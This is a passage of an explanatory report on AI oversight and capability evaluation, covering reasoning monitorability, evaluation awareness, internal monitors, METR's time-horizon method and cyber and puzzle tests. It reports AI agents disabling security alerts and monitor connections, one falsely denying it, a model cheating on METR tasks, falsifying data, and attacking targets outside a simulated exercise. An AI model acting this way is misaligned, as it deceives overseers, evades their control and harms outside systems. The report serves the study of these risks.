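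Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over the reasoning it writes. When AISI gave instructions about how the reasoning should look, Astra followed them in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. This control makes the written reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing, although it weakens as the reasoning gets longer. In OpenAI's tests, when a task required long reasoning, Astra could not conceal that reasoning from a full-record monitor. The immediate risk is therefore misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning, and Astra can do far more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

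This complicates one of OpenAI's main safety results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that went undetected. OpenAI does have other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests that score its actions directly.

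Future models might reason entirely in their internal state, a design known as *latent reasoning*. The AISI experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear.

Ordinary training could also make written reasoning less useful. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several earlier models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, but expects that enough such pressure would cause one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative sources out of training so that those sources remain an independent check.

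### Reading a model's internal state

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, a developer could try to read its internal activations instead. Taylor and colleagues call these *white-box* methods a promising backstop but say they are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced tools are still experimental.

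A probe can be less capable than the model it reads, which makes it attractive when every available monitor is weaker. But it must still detect the right pattern in each new model, and a probe built from human examples of deception might miss a form that no person had thought to label. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts change during training and whether this makes probes harder to build. The AISI experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter.

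Another option is to train models to be honest about what they have done. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, this could become a central part of oversight. They disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over to real use, because a model could learn to be honest only where training rewards it.

### Models that recognise a test

If an AI model can tell when someone is testing it, it may behave well only during tests, so it can pass an audit and still be dangerous. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

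Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

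The trend isn't limited to OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than its earlier models.

More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

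To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This check also relied on an older model, and the newer Astra might notice signs of a simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly prohibited internet use, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so it may have attacked because it thought no real system was at risk. AISI does not yet know how much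 this influenced Astra's actions.

For the same reason, the experts disagreed about *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. A model may misbehave because it thinks the scenario is unreal, or behave well because it recognises the test. The disagreement affects how far a developer can rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model.

Some problems appear only after the audit. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored use that followed. Long sessions with network access were hard to test in 24 hours.

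Audits also improve after a model's release. EleutherAI compared results in Anthropic's model documentation and found that newer audit tools detected more misbehaviour in the same older models. Newer tools might raise more false alarms, so some of the increase may not be real. Even so, a clean audit at release partly reflects what the tools could find at the time. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and the settings in which people used them, so that auditors can re-examine them with better tools.

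### Which model watches which

OpenAI has mostly used its strongest available models as monitors. In early 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor its internal coding sessions, including the agents' reasoning. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. Comparing its alerts with employee reports is a useful check, but it can't reveal misbehaviour that both missed.

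In August 2026, Anthropic was using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the output of its most common internal agent set-ups. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company by then had Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. The post also lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The evaluation group METR has nevertheless questioned how strong Anthropic's monitoring is.

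A monitor as strong as the agent may share its blind spots, as judges often do. A copy of an agent that can't be trusted can't be trusted either. It makes sense to also run an older model over the same sessions, as OpenAI has done, if the older model makes different mistakes. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods fail together.

Replacing a model creates another gap in oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. They argue that a new model behaves differently from the old one as soon as it is introduced, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. Their analysis is based on public descriptions, so it identifies weak points but not how often they cause trouble.

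The reviews can also come too late. OpenAI's arrived about 30 minutes after the session, when a colleague might already have accepted the agent's code. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty session summaries a week. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by outside customers. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem.

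Google DeepMind's safety argument assumed that AI systems inside the company would be overseen at least as well as employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument describes this oversight only abstractly. It also warns of circularity if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee them.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

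OpenAI reported two incidents from October 2026 in which agents weakened monitoring. In the first, on 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent had earlier been told not to send any messages while searching old workplace messages, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts too.

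OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new system had removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the code would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the agents as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. It also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

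Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but also that it did not have a satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain by eagerness alone, though two incidents are too few to establish a motive.

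Astra's release tests had not predicted this. In one test, OpenAI had a second model block an action and watched what the agent did next. Astra never tried to get past the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the October incident, Astra was following an ordinary instruction, and the reported account doesn't mention a second model blocking any action. OpenAI had cautioned in the system card that a perfect result on these tests did not mean the model would respect every restriction elsewhere.

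A more capable monitor alone would not have solved the problem, because it still couldn't have read records that no longer reached it or warned people through alerts that were off. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests for whether they tend to evade it. Checking that the monitor is still connected may not require an AI judge. An ordinary program outside the agent's control could do this without understanding the agent's work or relying on its answer.

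## METR's time-horizon tests and the models too strong for them

An ordinary program can also mark a test, which largely removes the need for an AI judge. But the test still won't measure a new model's ability well if it has too few tasks that are hard for the model. The best-known example is the test that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses to measure a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons became one of the most cited pieces of evidence for fast AI progress. By the spring of 2026, the test had few tasks left that the best models couldn't complete.

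### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and a program marks the result. METR defines a task's *human time* as the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts.

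*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs the model on every task, six times each, and fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

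Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The odds are 4 to 1 in its favour on the short tasks and 4 to 1 against it on the long ones. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the curve through both points halves the odds with every doubling:

| Human time | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4:1 | 2:1 | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:4 | 1:8 |
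| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. With time in minutes, β is about 0.69 and α about 4.79.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

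The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knew the code.

The estimates are imprecise even when the suite has enough hard tasks. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeating the calculation many times on random redraws of its data.

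### When the hard tasks run out

The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. Without enough failures on long tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies outside the data.

Extending the curve beyond the longest tasks can give badly misleading results. Suppose a stronger model succeeds on 80% of the eight-hour tasks, the longest available. If it also succeeds on 95% of the half-hour tasks, the extended curve crosses 50% at about 94 hours. If it succeeds on only 90% of them, the curve crosses 50% at about 915 hours. The lower score on short tasks produces a horizon nearly ten times as long because it makes the curve flatter.

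METR anticipated the problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper bound from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

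Claude Opus 4.6 quickly overtook this improvement, as Ajeya Cotra of METR describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and wrote that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

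METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Because of this ceiling effect, METR declined to give precise figures above 16 hours. It said the suite could still distinguish a *much* more capable model from the best public ones, but not well enough for exact comparisons or extrapolation.

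An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is enough for someone arguing for more caution, because it shows that a model can do certain things. A developer arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit, which a test with a ceiling can't reliably provide.

#### Why METR didn't just add longer tasks

Before the Mythos result came out, the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR had added so few tasks when it needed some lasting 16 hours to five days.

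Cost is probably part of the reason METR has measured human times for so few long tasks. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of skilled work, and a failed attempt adds nothing to METR's average time. Even in the expanded suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

A long task also has to be one piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. It prefers something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Such a task needs clear instructions and a program that can mark the result correctly. When METR revised the suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could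 easily get credit without doing the work.

A full evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, because the equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs.

Tasks that are easier to specify and mark may give a misleading picture of what agents can do. Agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding test, than on METR's main suite. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes two possible explanations from METR: MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, or AI companies already train on similar tasks. Either would make success on MirrorCode a poor guide to how agents do on messier work of the same length.

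Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models already tested. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a larger suite can measure newer models better, but it can still be unclear how much of an apparent speed-up comes from the models rather than the change in tasks.

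### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same standard set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

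Depending on what METR did with those attempts, the same data gave three very different answers:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of the three ways to score a shortcut is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

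The choice also affects how Sol compares with earlier models. Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. Under either of the other two rules, it was far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but a trend based on earlier models can't show whether a new one has departed from it.

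METR's test was supposed to do without AI judges, but cheating is a reason to use them. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. If a model cheats in a way that none of these methods catches, the run counts as a success.

METR took some reassurance from the evaluation because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported incidents from its own use of the model, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might become *more* worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's lower count of flags could have the same explanation.

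### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new evaluation of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. METR still measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, so the accuracy of a horizon in the new range depends on the accuracy of the time estimates for the longest tasks.

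The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

These two figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. METR tested Mythos Preview in March, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Six months of growth at that rate would take a 16-hour horizon to about 50 hours. That is only a rough check, because METR gave 16 hours as a minimum.

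It is harder to say whether progress is speeding up, since METR has published several doubling times:

| Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Expanded, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
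| Expanded, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | frontier models | about 110 days | 10-fold |

On both task suites, time horizons have grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. Beyond that, the choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate about as much as anything the models did. The November estimate shows slower growth than one of METR's January estimates and almost the same growth as another.

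#### Tasks that need judgement

The update's other tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reports of the results on the first task don't quite agree on where the best models stand. Newsroom America says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Both reports agree that models are still much worse at designing evaluations than at coding. If the "borderline" rating is right, models have also made real progress within a year.

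Both tasks require skills that a developer would rely on if it handed its testing of new models over to AI. The AI would have to decide what a new model might be able to do and how to detect it, and it would have to judge arguments on subjects with no answer key.

The scores are also expensive and partly subjective, because METR's researchers have to read what the models produce. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticized predictions that AI will rapidly take over work, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short.

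One likely cause of the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

#### How far the benchmark is from real work

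OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the day after METR's update. Naam estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch's index and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

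The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam compared real work with horizons extrapolated from another index, not with METR's measurements. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in more than length. An employee's request may depend on earlier conversations or on knowledge of the company's code, and METR deliberately leaves such context out of its tasks.

The direction of the gap is less surprising, because METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people, rather than a program, judged the work as a whole. An agent's code can pass every automatic test and still be work a colleague would reject. METR's horizons are therefore better evidence of what models can do when the goal is clear than of how much of a job they can take over.

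### What the statistical critiques leave standing

Three analyses of the time-horizon calculation, from October and November 2026, find more wrong with individual horizons, and with common interpretations of them, than with the overall trend.

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals on models' horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be between about 4 and 23 hours.

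Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error that makes every human time too long by the same factor also makes every model's horizon too long by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same.

An error that grows with difficulty would not cancel out this way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gives its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. If it does, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and METR may be underestimating how fast horizons grow.

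#### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. They used results from 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was, and plotted that difficulty against human time. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

The line was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases look the same size on METR's chart.

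This mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the plot needed only a simple rescaling to match METR's chart almost exactly. The rise on the chart therefore seems to reflect real improvement on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is doubtful.

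Their warning matters more for the tasks METR has begun to add. The data they analysed included no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a slightly better model could jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. If the line gets steeper, a large improvement could look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the difficulty plot alongside the horizons so readers can see which of these is happening.

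#### What the curve can't show about a single task

Some researchers have used METR's curve to infer what happens during a task. In 2025, Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of going wrong for each minute the task would take a human, so its chance of success has a half-life, halving with each fixed increase in task length. Later fits seemed to show the risk declining as the task went on, and Ord changed his mind.

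Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve isn't enough to settle this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk in every hour. The agent then succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The hourly risk is constant for every task, but in these totals it appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to about 24% in the second, because most of the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks.

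Running the same task several times gives some of the missing information by separating tasks that are always hard from runs that failed by chance. It also shows how much shorter the horizon gets when a model has to succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. On that basis, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a four-in-a-row horizon of around 7 hours.

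The 80% horizon is even less certain. Jonas Moss, whose work Zhao also cites, found that it changed by about a factor of ten when he allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Naam's ratios use the 80% level, which is another reason not to rely on their exact size.

Even repeated runs don't test the assumption that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a short task. Zhao checked this in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could mark every step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the *first* steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect.

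This effect appeared in two models on small artificial tasks, so its size may not carry over to METR's suite. But it undermines the practice of measuring a model on short tasks and calculating how it would do on a month-long project, which is tempting for evaluators who find long tasks too expensive to run.

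## Tests on which every earlier model scored near zero

A test has a floor effect when every model scores near zero on it. METR's suite had the opposite problem, too few tasks that were hard enough for the best models. In 2026, models went from almost no success to near-perfect scores within months on two tests that had shown a floor effect. These were a simulated company network that the UK's AISI built to test hacking ability, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

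### Why a score of zero gives so little information

Suppose that a model's ability and a task's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and that success follows a logistic curve like the one METR uses:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

| Ability minus difficulty | −8 | −5 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.3% |

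On a test with 100 tasks of equal difficulty, a model 5 units below that difficulty solves none of them about half the time, and a model 8 units below solves none 97% of the time. An evaluator who sees a score of 0 or 1 can't tell which model it is. Yet if models gain one unit every two months, the first is ten months from solving half the tasks and the second is sixteen.

The curve also makes steady progress look sudden. Going from 8 units below the midpoint to 5 below adds less than one solved task, while the same three-unit gain from 1.5 below to 1.5 above raises the score from 18 to 82.

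More attempts would reveal the difference, but they get expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs about 450 attempts if the success rate is 0.7% and about 8,900 if it is 0.03%. A typical run on AISI's network with the newest model cost $168. At that price, the attempts would cost about $75,000 and $1.5 million, respectively.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In its earlier ranges, the weaknesses formed a sequence of steps from first access to the final goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, "The Last Ones", which represents a small, weakly defended company.

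AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the work took five months.

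The models received one objective, control of the research part of the network, and no further help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

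Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one, according to AISI's caveats listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models' safeguards were off. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was responding to incidents. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

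The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, so it doesn't closely resemble most companies' networks. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But it noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

None of these conditions explains why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. The setup error is the most serious problem, because the test doesn't show how the newer models would have done on the network AISI meant to build. The error weakens the evidence about hardened networks more than it weakens the comparison between models.

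#### How large was the step?

A dozen runs are too few to measure the size of a change from no successes to all successes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and one that succeeds 22% of the time has the same chance of failing 12 times in a row. Those two rates are only 2.5 units apart on the logistic scale. If AISI gave Sol a similar number of runs, the real gap is probably larger than that, since a gap that small would require an unlikely result from both models, but the test can't show how much larger.

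Long tasks also magnify small improvements. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If every step is equally hard and a model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing depends on its reliability at each step like this:

| Reliability per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing 32 steps | 0.08% | 3.4% | 19% | 52% | 72% |

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. In a simple model where each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the success rate. With only ten attempts per version, the difference could also be due to chance. Zero Energy has no fixed sequence of steps, but a model attacking it still has to get many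 things right in one run.

Partial success on The Last Ones shows that there can be a stage between never solving a test and always solving it. AISI has reported Zero Energy results for only three models, all from OpenAI. A model between Sol and Astra might have solved it some of the time. AISI expects to test models from other developers.

A test with tasks at many levels of difficulty gives a better idea of how much a new model has improved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes one such test, FrontierCyber, which Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). This is a large improvement, about 1.2 logistic units if all the challenges are treated as equally hard. The true shift on a typical challenge is probably bigger, because mixing easy and hard challenges flattens the overall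 curve. Sol was already capable at hacking by this measure, which its score of zero on Zero Energy did not show at all.

An evaluator can also produce near-zero scores by stopping a model too soon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) when it estimated how fast hacking ability was growing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million limit, AISI would probably have recorded mostly failures for a model that succeeded every time.

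Even with that limit, AISI's projections were too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the set-up

The non-profit ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well an AI agent handles unfamiliar situations. Its games are turn-based and come without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

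Much of what followed depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two:

- The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Between requests, a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to carry forward.
- The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue to use its earlier work.

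The difference is like that between playing an unfamiliar board game from your own notes and playing it from memory. A player relying on notes may have to work out again why a move failed if they didn't write down the reason.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
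| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The adapter might have helped Sol as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company, puzzled by Sol's low score, tripled it by letting the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, so Sol scored well above zero under conditions that suited it, though OpenAI's test may not be directly comparable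 with ARC Prize's.

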